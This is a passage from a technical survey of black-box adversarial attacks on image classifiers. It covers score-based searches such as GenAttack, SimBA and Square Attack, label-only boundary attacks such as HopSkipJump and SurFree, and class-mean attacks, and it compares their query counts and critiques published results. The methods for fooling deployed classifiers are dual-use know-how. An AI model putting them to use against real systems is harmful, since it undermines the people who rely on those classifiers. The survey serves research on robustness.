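
ZOO and GenAttack solve different problems. ZOO searches for the smallest L2 change and may continue after its first success, while GenAttack stops at its first success within a fixed L∞ budget. Alzantot and colleagues set that budget to ZOO's mean L∞ change, so the results look alike by that measure, but ZOO does not try to keep the L∞ change small. They report the queries "necessary for success" without making clear whether ZOO's count includes queries made after the first success. On ImageNet, ZOO's median covers only the 18 images on which it succeeded.

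ZOO's query count also varies by source. *They Might Not Be Giants* (Mosli, Wright and colleagues, 2019) puts it at 384,000 on MNIST and 128,000 on CIFAR-10, calculated from the iterations that ZOO's inventors reported. By these figures, GenAttack would need about 390 times fewer queries on MNIST and 160 times fewer on CIFAR-10. Even these figures may be off, since the 384,000 for MNIST allows only one query for each slope instead of two, which makes it half the count for a full run. GenAttack clearly needs far fewer queries than ZOO, but a ratio in the thousands reflects an easier task as well as a better search.

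NES is a fairer comparison for GenAttack because both attacks stop at the first success within an L∞ budget of 0.05. Alzantot and colleagues report a median of 14,737 queries for NES on Inception-v3, a third more than for GenAttack. The median originally reported for NES, measured on different images, was 11,550, nearly the same as GenAttack's.

Genetic search has a clearer advantage over ZOO when the model rounds its input, because rounding can erase ZOO's tiny probes, while the genetic candidates differ by much more. Against an ImageNet classifier that first removed three bits of colour depth, GenAttack succeeded on 95% of images and ZOO on 8%.

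### Swarms

Mosli and colleagues replaced breeding with *particle swarm optimisation*. Each candidate, or particle, moves through the space of images. Its velocity combines its previous velocity with pulls towards the best position it has found and the best position any particle has found. Their attack uses only the direction of this velocity and sets the step length separately.

The untargeted attack AdversarialPSO averaged 593 queries on MNIST with a 96.3% success rate, 1,224 on CIFAR-10 with 99.6%, and 2,833 on ImageNet with 82%. These success rates aren't for a fixed L∞ limit, because the attack doubles both its step and its limit after five iterations without progress. It tries to remove unnecessary changes only after it has succeeded. The mean L2 change on CIFAR-10 was 1.41, about seven times ZOO's.

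In a separate test on 100 CIFAR-10 images, without the doubling, a larger population succeeded more often but needed more queries. At an L∞ limit of 0.15, ten particles succeeded on 63% of images and a hundred succeeded on 96%, using on average 215 and 1,618 queries respectively.

### SimBA: one direction at a time

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, introduced SimBA, which doesn't use a population. It starts with a set of directions of length 1, all at right angles to each other. At each step the attacker picks an unused direction q at random and queries x + εq, where ε is here the step size. If the probability of the true class falls, the attacker keeps the change. Otherwise the attacker tries x − εq, and discards q if that doesn't lower the probability either.

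In the two-feature example with a step of 0.4, raising x₁ lifts the score from −3.68 to −1.37, so the attacker keeps the change. Raising x₂ lowers the score, so the attacker lowers x₂ instead, which brings the score to 0.32. This takes three queries after the first one at (0, 0).

By the Pythagorean theorem, T kept steps of size ε give an L2 change of √T·ε. With the step size of 0.2 that Guo and colleagues used, 400 kept steps produce a change of length 4. Taking larger steps lets the attacker use fewer queries but makes the change more visible.

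SimBA's directions can be single pixel values or low-frequency waves from the *discrete cosine transform* (DCT), which spread a smooth pattern over the whole image. Adding or subtracting a random direction lowered the true class's probability for 73% of pixel directions and 98% of waves. On ResNet-50, untargeted attacks averaged 1,665 queries with pixels and 1,283 with waves, and both succeeded on about 98% of images. Targeted attacks averaged 7,899 queries with pixels and 8,824 with waves. The wave version needed fewer queries on most images, but about 2.5% of its targeted attacks still failed after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version's targeted attacks succeeded on every image.

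Guo and colleagues measured 5,251 queries and 80.5% success for the bandit attack on ResNet-50. In a later comparison on the same architecture, with an L2 budget of 5, the bandit attack averaged 939 queries and succeeded on 93.2% of images. SimBA with waves averaged 582 queries in that comparison but succeeded on only 87.3% of images. SimBA's lead therefore depends a good deal on how researchers run the baseline and how much they allow the image to change.

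### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) point out in *Square Attack* that SimBA adds only a small change at each step and can't undo a poor one, because no later direction overlaps with it. Their attack uses nearly the whole perturbation budget from the start and can overwrite any part of the image repeatedly.

The L∞ version begins with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each colour channel of each stripe shifted by +ε or −ε at random. At every step the attacker picks a square at a random position and sets the perturbation inside it to +ε or −ε, with a random sign for each colour channel. Each step takes one query. If the gap between the true class's score and the highest other score shrinks, the attacker keeps the square; otherwise it restores the old values. The square initially covers 5% of the image, and a fixed schedule repeatedly halves its area. On a 224 × 224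 image, its side falls from 50 pixels to 3.

The L2 version needs an extra step because a larger change in one place leaves less of the L2 budget for the rest. It removes the change from one square and uses the freed budget on another.

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images at an L∞ budget of 0.05, with at most 10,000 queries per image. One competing attack used CMA, an evolution strategy that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and adjusts the distribution towards the best ones. Each table cell gives the mean and median queries over successful attacks, then the failure rate.

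| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 957 / 218, 3.4% | 727 / 136, 1.4% | 394 / 36, 2.0% |
| Evolution strategy (CMA) | 630 / 259, 0.8% | 270 / 143, 0.0% | 219 / 107, 0.1% |
| SignHunter | 471 / 95, 1.0% | 129 / 39, 0.1% | 95 / 43, 0.3% |
| Square Attack | 197 / 24, 0.3% | 73 / 11, 0.0% | 31 / 1, 0.0% |

The median of 1 query on VGG-16 means that the stripes alone fooled the classifier on at least half of the images. On Inception-v3, another variant of the evolution strategy had a median of 20 queries, compared with 24 for Square Attack, but it failed on 2.3% of images.

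The table omits ZOO and other attacks that minimise the change to the input, because Andriushchenko and colleagues consider these attacks' query counts too high for a useful comparison.

### Why the simple searches caught up

Feedback from queries solves much of the problem with random corners. Suppose the attacker redraws the signs of a random 5% of the pixel values and keeps the result only if the score improves. With a constant gradient and ε = 0.05, a redraw moves the input along the gradient by about ε√(2 × 0.05) = 0.016, in either direction. Because the attacker discards redraws that don't improve the score, the average gain is about 0.006 per query. At that rate, covering the distance of 0.37 would take about 60 queries. The rate falls as the attack proceeds, because each redraw also overwrites some earlier gains. Smaller redraws overwrite less, which is a good reason to shrink the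 squares over time.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested almost exactly this procedure on ResNet-50, and it succeeded on every image with a median of 132 queries. They then varied the shape of the change, its signs and the starting pattern, and every version had a failure rate of 0.0%.

| Pixels changed together | Signs | Start | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scattered | independent | random noise | 393 | 132 |
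| scattered | independent | stripes | 401 | 48 |
| scattered | one per colour | stripes | 339 | 53 |
| square | independent | stripes | 153 | 15 |
| square | one per colour | random noise | 91 | 26 |
| square | one per colour | stripes | 73 | 11 |

Squares help because the first layer of these networks applies small filters, each covering one window of neighbouring pixels at a time. A 10 × 10 square completely fills 64 windows of 3 × 3 pixels. A 4 × 25 rectangle has the same area but fills only 46, and a hundred scattered pixels will usually fill none. Using one sign for the whole square also lets the effects of neighbouring pixels add up where their slopes have the same sign.

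GenAttack's crossover picks each pixel value independently, so it breaks up any patch that worked. GenAttack also makes six queries before each round of selection, while Square Attack can build on a successful change after one query.

The best evidence that the patches matter more than the population is an attack that uses both. In *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances*, Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper (2022) evolved 70 images at a time, but started them with stripes and mutated them with squares, as Square Attack does. Adding the population made little difference. On 200 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 6/255, their median was 276 queries on Inception-v3 against 263 for Square Attack, 211 against 248 on ResNet-50, and 77 against 86 on VGG-16.

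Lapid and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results favour evolutionary search more, but the Square Attack baseline there looks faulty. Against Inception-v3, Square Attack succeeded on 95.5% of images at a perturbation budget of 6/255 but only 89.5% at 24/255, although any change that fits the smaller budget also fits the larger one. Lapid and colleagues left GenAttack out of their comparison because it is a targeted attack and their own is not.

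Random search can beat white-box attacks when a model's gradients are misleading. Andriushchenko and colleagues used an L2 budget of 2.5 to attack an MNIST classifier trained to resist L∞ attacks. The model still labelled 36% of images correctly after a white-box gradient attack with 100 random restarts, but only 2.4% after one run of Square Attack.

### GreedyPixel

Wang and colleagues returned to changing single pixels and tried to make the search exhaustive. For one pixel at a time, their attack, GreedyPixel, queries the model with all eight combinations of +ε and −ε for the three colours. It keeps the best combination if it improves on the current image. This is the four-corner search from the two-feature example, repeated at every pixel with eight corners.

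The attacker ranks pixels by the size of their gradients in a surrogate model to decide which to try first. The attack therefore needs a trained local model as well as score access to the target. Wang and colleagues use the target's logits, but an attacker who sees all the probabilities can compute the same loss, because the difference between two logits equals the difference between the corresponding log-probabilities.

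At an L∞ budget of 4/255 and a limit of 20,000 queries, untargeted attacks succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, averaging 1,997 queries. On ImageNet, they succeeded on 60% of images against ResNet-50, averaging 13,152 queries, and on 37.8% against a vision transformer, which doesn't rely on convolutional filters. The averages appear to count each failed attack as 20,000 queries. The surrogate helped only modestly, since with the pixels in random order the attack still succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, averaging 2,220 queries, and on 54.9% of ImageNet images against ResNet-50.

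The difference between the datasets comes mostly from image size. One pass over a CIFAR-10 image takes 8,192 queries (32 × 32 pixels at 8 queries each), while one pass over a 224 × 224 photograph takes 401,408. With a limit of 20,000 queries, the attacker can visit only 2,500 pixels, about 5% of the photograph. Raising the limit to 100,000 brought the success rate on ResNet-50 to 98.1%.

After one full pass over the pixels, changing a single pixel may still reduce the loss, because in a neural network a later change can alter the best choice for an earlier pixel. Wang and colleagues claim that no such improvement remains, which would be true if each pixel affected the loss independently. The attacker can be sure that none remains only after a complete pass that changes nothing.

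GreedyPixel uses the extra queries to make changes that are hard to see. In a study with 30 participants, 49 of 50 altered ImageNet images passed as indistinguishable from the originals. Square Attack needed only 73 queries on average against a ResNet-50, but its perturbation budget of 0.05 was about three times 4/255. Wang and colleagues did not run Square Attack in their main comparisons, so their results don't show which attack would need fewer queries at the same perturbation budget.

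## Finding the decision boundary from labels alone

An attacker who sees only labels learns almost nothing from small changes to the original input. In the two-feature example, the model returns A everywhere within 0.51 of (0, 0). Random search fails too, because without scores all failed attempts look the same. In *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe the difficulty as a discontinuous objective, because labels flip only near the decision boundary.

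Random noise flips the label only when it is very strong, because its effects on the score mostly cancel out. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far images are from a ResNet-50's decision boundary in various directions. The median L2 distance was 46.7 in the direction of Gaussian noise and 54.2 towards a random image of another class.

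A *boundary-based attack* starts from an input that the model already labels wrongly, even if it looks very different from the original input, and moves it closer to the original while keeping the wrong label. An untargeted attack can start from noise, while a targeted attack usually starts from a real image of the target class.

The first step is a binary search along the line between the two inputs. The attacker queries the midpoint, keeps whichever half has different labels at its ends, and repeats. In the two-feature example, the attacker starts from (3, 1), which the model labels B, and searches towards (0, 0). The model's labels at each queried fraction of the way from (0, 0) to (3, 1) are 0.5 (B), 0.25 (A), 0.375 (B), 0.3125 (B) and 0.28125 (B). The search settles at 0.28, the point (0.84, 0.28).

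This adversarial example is farther from the original than it needs to be. Its L∞ distance is 0.84, compared with a minimum of 0.368, and its L2 distance is 0.885, compared with a minimum of 0.515. Binary search only finds where one line crosses the boundary, so to get closer, the attacker has to find the boundary's orientation.

### A random walk along the boundary

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which does this by trial and error. Each round has two parts:

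1. The attacker draws a random direction, scales it to a fraction δ of the current distance from the original, and adjusts the result so that the new image is exactly as far from the original as the old one. This is the *orthogonal step*. If the new image loses the wrong label, the attacker discards it.
2. If it keeps the wrong label, the attacker moves it towards the original by a fraction ε of the distance and queries again. If the label survives this too, the new image replaces the old one.

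Here ε is a step size, not the perturbation budget. In the two-feature example, a sideways step from (0.84, 0.28) to (0.88, 0.11) stays in B and allows a step inwards. The same step in the opposite direction lands in A.

The attack adjusts both step sizes as it goes. A smooth boundary is nearly flat at small scales, so about half of small sideways steps from it stay on the wrong side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the boundary to be treated as flat, and the attack reduces their size, δ. If half or more do, it increases δ. It adjusts ε, the size of the inward steps, in the same way, based on how often those steps succeed. The attack has converged when ε approaches zero.

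The Boundary Attack's final images were about as close to the originals as those of white-box attacks. On ResNet-50, its median squared change per pixel value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the Carlini–Wagner attack, two strong white-box attacks. But it needed about 1.2 million queries per image to converge, while DeepFool needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes through the network. Brendel and colleagues point out that an attacker who only wants an imperceptible change can stop much earlier.

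An attack that ignores the scores can also work when a network's gradients vanish. *Defensive distillation* is a training method that causes this by pushing the network's probabilities very close to 0 and 1. A simple white-box gradient attack failed completely against distilled networks, but the Boundary Attack still worked. Distillation raised its median squared change only from 0.0036 to 0.0042 on MNIST, but somewhat more than doubled it on CIFAR-10.

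### Estimating the normal from labels

The Boundary Attack discards every failed step, although a failure also gives information about the boundary's direction. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses both successes and failures to estimate the boundary's *normal*, the direction at right angles to it.

Let φ(x′) be +1 if the model gives x′ a label the attacker wants, and −1 otherwise. From a point xₜ on the boundary, the attacker sends B probes in random directions u₁, …, u_B of length 1 and computes

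v = 1/(B − 1) · Σ [φ(xₜ + δu_b) − φ̄] u_b

where φ̄ is the average of the B answers. Directions that keep the wrong label count positively and the others negatively, so the sum points into the wrong class. Subtracting φ̄ reduces the noise when xₜ lies slightly off the boundary and most probes return the same answer.

One round of the attack, usually called HopSkipJump, then goes as follows. The attacker finds the boundary by binary search, estimates the normal, and takes a step along it of length

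ξₜ = ‖xₜ − x‖ / √t

where x is the original and t counts the rounds. If the step lands on an unwanted label, the attacker halves it until it doesn't. A new binary search towards x starts the next round.

In the two-feature example, four probes around (0.84, 0.28) are enough for the L∞ version. The model returns B when x₁ is raised or x₂ is lowered, and A for the opposite changes, so the signs of the normal are (+, −). The attacker takes a step of 0.84 in that direction to (1.68, −0.56), then clips both features to within c of the original and searches for the smallest c at which the model still returns B. This gives (0.368, −0.368), the best possible L∞ attack.

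The L2 version approaches the minimum distance of 0.515 gradually. With the exact normal, the distance falls from 0.885 to 0.579 after one round and to 0.535 after two.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove that with exact gradients, and step sizes that shrink as t^(−q) for some q between ½ and 1, the attack converges to a point where the line back to the original meets the boundary at right angles. That need not be the nearest such point. (The √t in their own step size corresponds to q = ½, just outside the range of the theorem.)

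Labels turn out to be surprisingly informative at the boundary. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, calculate what an attacker loses by knowing only the sign of each slope. For q random directions at right angles to each other, the expected squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is

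(1/d) · [2(q − 1)/π + 1]

With exact slopes it would be q/d. The signs alone therefore keep about 64% of what the exact slopes would give.

This works only if the attacker starts at the boundary. In d dimensions, a probe of length δ typically moves only δ/√d along the normal to the boundary. If the starting point is further from the boundary than that, the model returns the same label for nearly all probes. HopSkipJump sets δ to 1/d of the current distance to the original image, so its binary search has to locate the boundary to within d^(−3/2) times that distance. For a 224 × 224 colour image, where d = 150,528, the search takes about 26 queries per round.

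At an L2 distance of 30 from the original, such a probe changes a typical pixel value by only about 0.0000005. Rounding to 256 levels would erase this change, so with these settings the attacker needs a model that accepts unrounded pixel values.

The number of probes per round starts at 100 and grows with √t, so 1,000 queries allow only about five rounds on such an image, and 25,000 allow about fifty. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright compared their attack with the Boundary Attack and with Opt, an earlier label-only attack. The table gives median L2 distances after 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 queries, each taken over 1,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 100 for ImageNet.

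| Network and goal | Boundary Attack | Opt | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, untargeted | 2.78 / 2.34 / 0.27 | 2.07 / 0.77 / 0.29 | 0.56 / 0.21 / 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, targeted | 7.83 / 5.91 / 0.59 | 8.21 / 4.76 / 1.06 | 2.53 / 0.41 / 0.21 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, untargeted | 36.86 / 31.95 / 2.71 | 33.60 / 13.91 / 5.26 | 9.75 / 2.30 / 0.84 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, targeted | 87.49 / 82.91 / 40.92 | 84.38 / 71.83 / 53.78 | 71.99 / 38.79 / 10.95 |

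Targeted attacks on ImageNet remain hard. After 20,000 queries, the median distance from the original image was still about what untargeted attacks reached after 1,000. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright suspect that an arbitrary image of the target class is often a bad starting point.

Under L∞, the untargeted ImageNet attack reached a median distance of 0.057 after 1,000 queries. Square Attack, which uses the model's scores, needed a median of 11 queries to get within 0.05 on the same architecture. The two attacks were tested on different images, but that cannot explain so large a gap.

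### Skipping the gradient estimate

The adversarial example does not improve while HopSkipJump is querying the model to estimate the normal to the decision boundary. In *SurFree*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020) plotted distance against the number of queries and found long plateaus wherever an attack was estimating the normal. Their own attack skips this estimate and uses the queries to try more directions.

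Let x_b be a boundary point at distance D from the original x, and u the direction from x to x_b. The attacker picks a random direction v at right angles to u and looks only at the plane that contains both. If the boundary crosses this plane in a straight line, the closest point on that line is the foot of the perpendicular from x. By Thales' theorem, the foot lies on the circle that has the segment from x to x_b as its diameter. The attacker therefore needs to search only the points of that circle:

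z(θ) = x + D cos θ · (u cos θ + v sin θ)

Each of these points is D cos θ from the original, so a larger angle means a smaller change. If the boundary is straight and z(θ) has the wrong label, all the points at smaller angles on the same side also have the wrong label, so binary search can find the largest angle that still gives the wrong label. The two-feature example has only one plane, and a search of the whole circle would find the nearest boundary point, at an L2 distance of 0.515 and an angle of 54°.

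SurFree first tries 30°, 20° and 10° on both sides. If all six queries fail, it slightly reduces the angles and draws a new direction. If one succeeds, it refines the angle in at most ten more queries. Each new direction is at right angles to the last hundred.

The choice of directions matters a lot. When the directions were random pixel noise, the mean L2 distance on ImageNet was 17.20 after 1,000 queries. It fell to 10.22 when Maho and colleagues instead drew smooth patterns from blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and made them stronger where the original image had stronger patterns of the same kind.

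The q/d rule for gradient estimates gives a rough idea of how fast such a search can go. Suppose the boundary is flat, its nearest point is at distance D₀, and the attacker has fully searched q random directions at right angles. These directions capture an average share q/d of the normal's squared length. The best point the attacker can reach with them is then at a distance of about

D ≈ D₀ √(d/q)

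For d = 150,528, an attacker needs about 1,500 directions to get within ten times the minimum perturbation, and about 38,000 to get within twice the minimum. The minimum on these networks is so small that a perturbation ten times as large can still be hard to see, so label-only attacks are usable with far fewer queries than there are pixel values.

By this rule, quadrupling the queries should halve the distance. HopSkipJump's median distance on ImageNet fell somewhat faster, from 2.30 at 5,000 queries to 0.84 at 20,000.

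Little of this was new in 2020. A watermark detector is also a classifier with two labels, and attacks on such detectors date back to 1997. Maho and colleagues trace three techniques to those attacks: binary search for the boundary, gradient estimates at boundary points, and reduced search spaces.

### A curve instead of a number

A boundary-based attack starts with a misclassified input and uses further queries to search for misclassified inputs closer to the original. Its result is therefore a curve showing the smallest distance found so far against the number of queries. The number of queries it needs depends on the distance chosen as the threshold for success.

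Maho and colleagues report the share of 350 ImageNet images for which each attack found an adversarial image within a given L2 distance of the original. All attacks targeted a ResNet-18 and began from the same starting points. Distances of 30, 10 and 5 correspond to typical changes of about 20, 7 and 3 per pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255.

| L2 threshold | HopSkipJump: 500 / 1,000 / 2,000 queries | SurFree: 500 / 1,000 / 2,000 queries |
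|---|---|---|
| 30 | 56% / 88% / 98% | 90% / 96% / 99% |
| 10 | 13% / 23% / 40% | 44% / 57% / 73% |
| 5 | 7% / 9% / 13% | 23% / 31% / 50% |

With 1,000 queries, SurFree succeeds on 96% of images or on 31%, depending on the threshold for success. SurFree was ahead of all its rivals for the first 750 queries, but by about 3,750 it had been overtaken by QEBA, a version of HopSkipJump that draws its probes from a smaller space. After 10,000 queries, the mean distances were 2.09 for QEBA, 2.72 for SurFree and 3.48 for a version of HopSkipJump that started with 10 probes per round instead of 100.

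Curves from different papers also disagree. HopSkipJump's published median distance of 9.75 after 1,000 queries means about half the images were within 10, but Maho and colleagues found only 23% within 10. The networks, images and starting points all differed. Some papers also report means while others report medians, and a few very difficult images can pull the mean far above the median.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

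Many recent attacks build a smooth objective out of labels. For a direction θ of length 1, let g(θ) be the distance from the original to the boundary along θ:

g(θ) = min { r > 0 : x + rθ has a label the attacker wants }

Although labels change abruptly, g usually changes gradually with θ, so the attacker can estimate its gradient and search for the direction with the shortest distance to the boundary. Opt measures g by binary search for each small change of direction, which takes many queries. Its successor, Sign-OPT, determines only whether g goes up or down. It tilts the direction slightly, keeps the distance the same and sends one query. If the label is still wrong, the boundary is closer in the new direction.

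ARS-OPT, an attack by Xu and colleagues, adds momentum to this approach. It keeps a running average of past movements and estimates the gradient slightly ahead of the current direction, where the search is likely to go next. Xu and colleagues prove that, for an idealised version, the gap to the optimum shrinks as 1/T² after T steps, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that g is smooth and convex, which isn't guaranteed for a neural network.

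The experiments used untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images against Inception-v4 and a Swin Transformer. The table gives mean L2 distances after 2,000 and 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Inception-v4 | Swin Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.53 / 11.65 | 45.86 / 10.64 |
| SurFree | 38.48 / 13.82 | 34.28 / 13.06 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.23 / 8.79 | 53.40 / 9.90 |
| QEBA | 16.54 / 3.66 | 31.11 / 7.02 |
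| ARS-OPT | 46.60 / 9.30 | 41.91 / 7.21 |
| ARS-OPT, smaller search space | 25.02 / 3.92 | 23.04 / 3.99 |
| ARS-OPT, guided by two surrogates | 9.91 / 3.05 | 12.73 / 3.23 |

Momentum helped on the Swin Transformer but not on Inception-v4, where Sign-OPT was slightly better at 10,000 queries. Drawing the probes from a smaller space of 3 × 56 × 56 values made much more difference, cutting the distance at 10,000 queries by more than half on Inception-v4 and by nearly half on the Swin Transformer. Among attacks without a surrogate, QEBA, from 2020, still had the lowest mean distance on Inception-v4 at 10,000 queries. For untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, the paper's claim to beat 13 earlier attacks therefore depends on the version with surrogates. In targeted attacks, ARS-OPT with the smaller space had the lowest mean distances on both networks after 20,000 queries, 7.38 and 3.79.

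SurFree does much worse in Xu and colleagues' comparison than in its own paper, possibly because they ran it without a reduced search space. They list it as an attack that doesn't use one, but its inventors drew directions from half of the frequency patterns.

Under L∞, the attacker can again limit the search to corners, where every feature changes by the same amount r, up or down. The RayS attack starts with all signs positive, flips the signs of large blocks of pixels, then smaller ones, and keeps each flip that brings the boundary closer. In the two-feature example, (+, +) reaches the boundary at r = 2.33, and flipping the second sign reduces r to 0.368.

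Liu and colleagues choose a better starting direction. They noticed that networks tend to be most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most within ordinary images. Their attack therefore draws noise with the same mix of frequencies as the image under attack and uses the sign of each noise value as the starting direction. It chooses this direction without queries and needs them only to find the boundary along it. On ResNet-50 the boundary was at a median L∞ distance of 0.069, compared with 0.341 for Gaussian noise and 0.533 for the RayS start. An attacker limited to a distance of 0.05 therefore starts the search close to that limit.

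The attack next flips whole runs of neighbouring pixels that have the same sign, because splitting a run can make the pixels' effects cancel. With blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, this leaves about 11,000 units to search instead of 150,000 pixel values. Liu and colleagues report higher success rates than earlier label-only attacks, especially with few queries.

By their bound, blind guessing would take about 1.5 × 10¹³ random sign patterns to have an even chance of finding one whose cosine with a CIFAR-10 gradient is at least 0.1. (The paper prints this number as 1.5¹³, which is less than 200.) The bound is pessimistic, but even a normal approximation gives about 46 million, which is still far too many.

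For targeted attacks, even finding a usable corner direction is difficult. The straight line to an image of the target class always ends in that class, but an attacker who keeps only the signs of the difference loses the relative sizes of the changes. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how often the sign direction still reaches the target class at any distance. The rate was 38.7% on CIFAR-10, 11.9% on CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and 10.1% on ImageNet. When the signs came from an image of another class, the rates were 21.5%, 3.6% and 0.5%.

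Their attack therefore makes many varied candidates from one or more target-class images, for example by adding noise or mixing two images, and queries the model once with each. Once a candidate works, the attack continues with the RayS search. Yuan and colleagues report that their attack had the highest success rate of six label-only attacks at 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 queries on all three datasets.

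### How many queries theory requires

For a linear classifier, an attacker can work out the whole boundary from labels. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, study an attacker who has one input of each class and may ask for the label of any other input, which learning theorists call a *membership query*. The attacker wants an input with the other label at nearly the lowest possible cost, where the cost is a weighted sum of the absolute changes to the features. If the features are continuous, Lowd and Meek prove that the attacker can get within any chosen factor 1 + ε of the minimum with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features. If the features are yes-or-no, such as whether a word occurs in an email, they guarantee at most twice the minimum, provided that all changes cost the same. (They also tried such attacks on spam filters.)

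The two-feature example shows why labels are enough. From the boundary point (0.84, 0.28), the attacker raises x₁ by 1, which changes the label to B, and then raises x₂ until the label returns to A. This takes an increase of 1.375, so the weight of x₁ is 1.375 times that of x₂ and has the opposite sign. With d features, d − 1 such searches give all the weights up to a common factor. At ten queries per search, a linear classifier of CIFAR-10 images requires about 31,000 queries. The attacker can then compute the best attack in any norm.

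Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2012), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extend the theory to curved boundaries. They assume two classes, one of which fills a *convex* region, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. When the size of a change is measured as the sum of absolute changes to the features, an attacker can find a change close to the smallest that evades the classifier with polynomially many queries, without reconstructing the boundary. With L2 distance, the number of queries can grow exponentially with d if the original input belongs to the convex class.

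A constructed example shows how this can happen. Suppose class A fills a ball of radius R around the original, except that a flat cut removes everything more than R/2 away in one unknown direction. Every query outside the missing piece gets the same answer as it would for a complete ball. A query can hit the missing piece only if its direction from the original is within 60° of the unknown direction. With 784 features, fewer than one random direction in 10⁵⁰ is that close. An attacker who never hits the missing piece ends up with a change twice as large as necessary and cannot tell that a smaller one exists.

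The networks in these experiments are evidently easier targets, since attackers who see only their labels get most of the way to the white-box distances. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, study what makes a classifier hard to attack with queries. They treat the decision boundary as random, because it depends on the training sample, and prove a lower bound on the number of queries an attacker needs to match the best white-box attack. The bound grows with the entropy of the boundary, which measures how uncertain the attacker is about where it lies. It gives meaningful guarantees for two classical learning algorithms on synthetic tasks, but not for the image networks that HopSkipJump and SurFree attack.

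## Attacks computed from data statistics

A classifier learns its decision boundary from its training data. An attacker who knows what the data look like can therefore guess, without querying the model, roughly where the boundary is and which way to push an input.

### The difference of means

The simplest guess is that the boundary crosses the line between two class averages. Let μₒ be the mean of the original class and μₜ the mean of the class the attacker wants. Bhagoji and colleagues use the attack

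x + ε · sign(μₜ − μₒ)

The attacker adds ε to each pixel that is brighter on average in the target class and subtracts ε from each pixel that is darker. Under an L2 budget, the attacker instead scales the vector of differences between the class means to length ε. In an untargeted attack, the attacker picks the class whose mean is nearest to μₒ in Euclidean distance.

The attacker needs labelled samples of the task to compute the means, but doesn't need a model or its scores and doesn't train anything. The direction doesn't depend on the individual image, so the attack pushes every 3 towards 8 in the same direction. With ten classes, 90 directions cover all targeted attacks and ten cover the untargeted ones.

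Clipping pixel values to the valid range reduces the size of the change, because a black pixel can't get any darker. At ε = 0.3, changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by the full 0.3 would give a Euclidean length of 8.4, but Bhagoji and colleagues report an average of 5.6.

Estimating the means doesn't take many samples. If a pixel's values have a standard deviation of 0.3 within each class, 100 images per class give the difference between two means a standard error of about 0.04. Pixels whose means differ by much more than that will nearly always get the right sign. The other pixels get a partly random sign, but the attack still moves them by the full ε.

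### When the direction is right

Suppose that two classes are equally common and follow normal distributions with means μ₀ and μ₁ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The best classifier compares the two densities at x. The logarithm of their ratio is

½(x − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ₀) − ½(x − μ₁)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ₁)

Both halves contain the same quadratic term, ½xᵀΣ⁻¹x, which cancels. This leaves

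(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − (μ₀ + μ₁)/2)

The best classifier is therefore linear, with weights w = Σ⁻¹m, where m = μ₁ − μ₀ is the difference of means.

The shortest L2 change that reaches the boundary is parallel to w. It is also parallel to m if m is an eigenvector of Σ. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) studies one such case, in which the classes differ along the directions of least variance. An attacker who knows only the means can't be sure that m and w are parallel unless all features have the same variance and are uncorrelated.

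The L∞ attack only requires the signs of w and m to agree. They always agree when the features are uncorrelated, even if the variances differ, because each weight is then mᵢ/σᵢ². Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, though, so the signs may differ.

In the two-feature example, the difference of means is (2, 1), so its signs are (+, +), and an attacker who follows them has to change both features by 2.33 to reach the boundary. The covariance-corrected direction, Σ⁻¹m = (5.79, −4.21), accounts for the correlation between the features. Its signs are (+, −), and following them reduces the required change to 0.368, which matches the best white-box attack without any queries. The attacker only needs to know that the correlation ρ is above 0.5, because the second weight is proportional to 1 − 2ρ and the attack uses only its sign.

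The difference of means goes wrong here because it does not account for how much the inputs vary. In the direction (+1, +1), the class means are 2.12 apart and the standard deviation within each class is 1.38. In the direction (+1, −1), the means are only 0.71 apart, but the standard deviation is 0.32. The classes overlap less in the second direction, so the best classifier gives it more weight.

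Taking signs weakens the attack further. If the attacker moves along m itself, the input reaches the boundary at the midpoint (1, 0.5), an L∞ change of 1. The sign step raises x₂ as much as x₁, even though raising x₂ lowers the score. If x₂ is recorded in units twice as large, its values halve and its weight doubles to −8.42. The sign step then lowers the score by 2.63 per unit, so a step of any size fails to reach the boundary. Moving far enough along m itself always crosses the best classifier's boundary, because m·w = mᵀΣ⁻¹m is positive.

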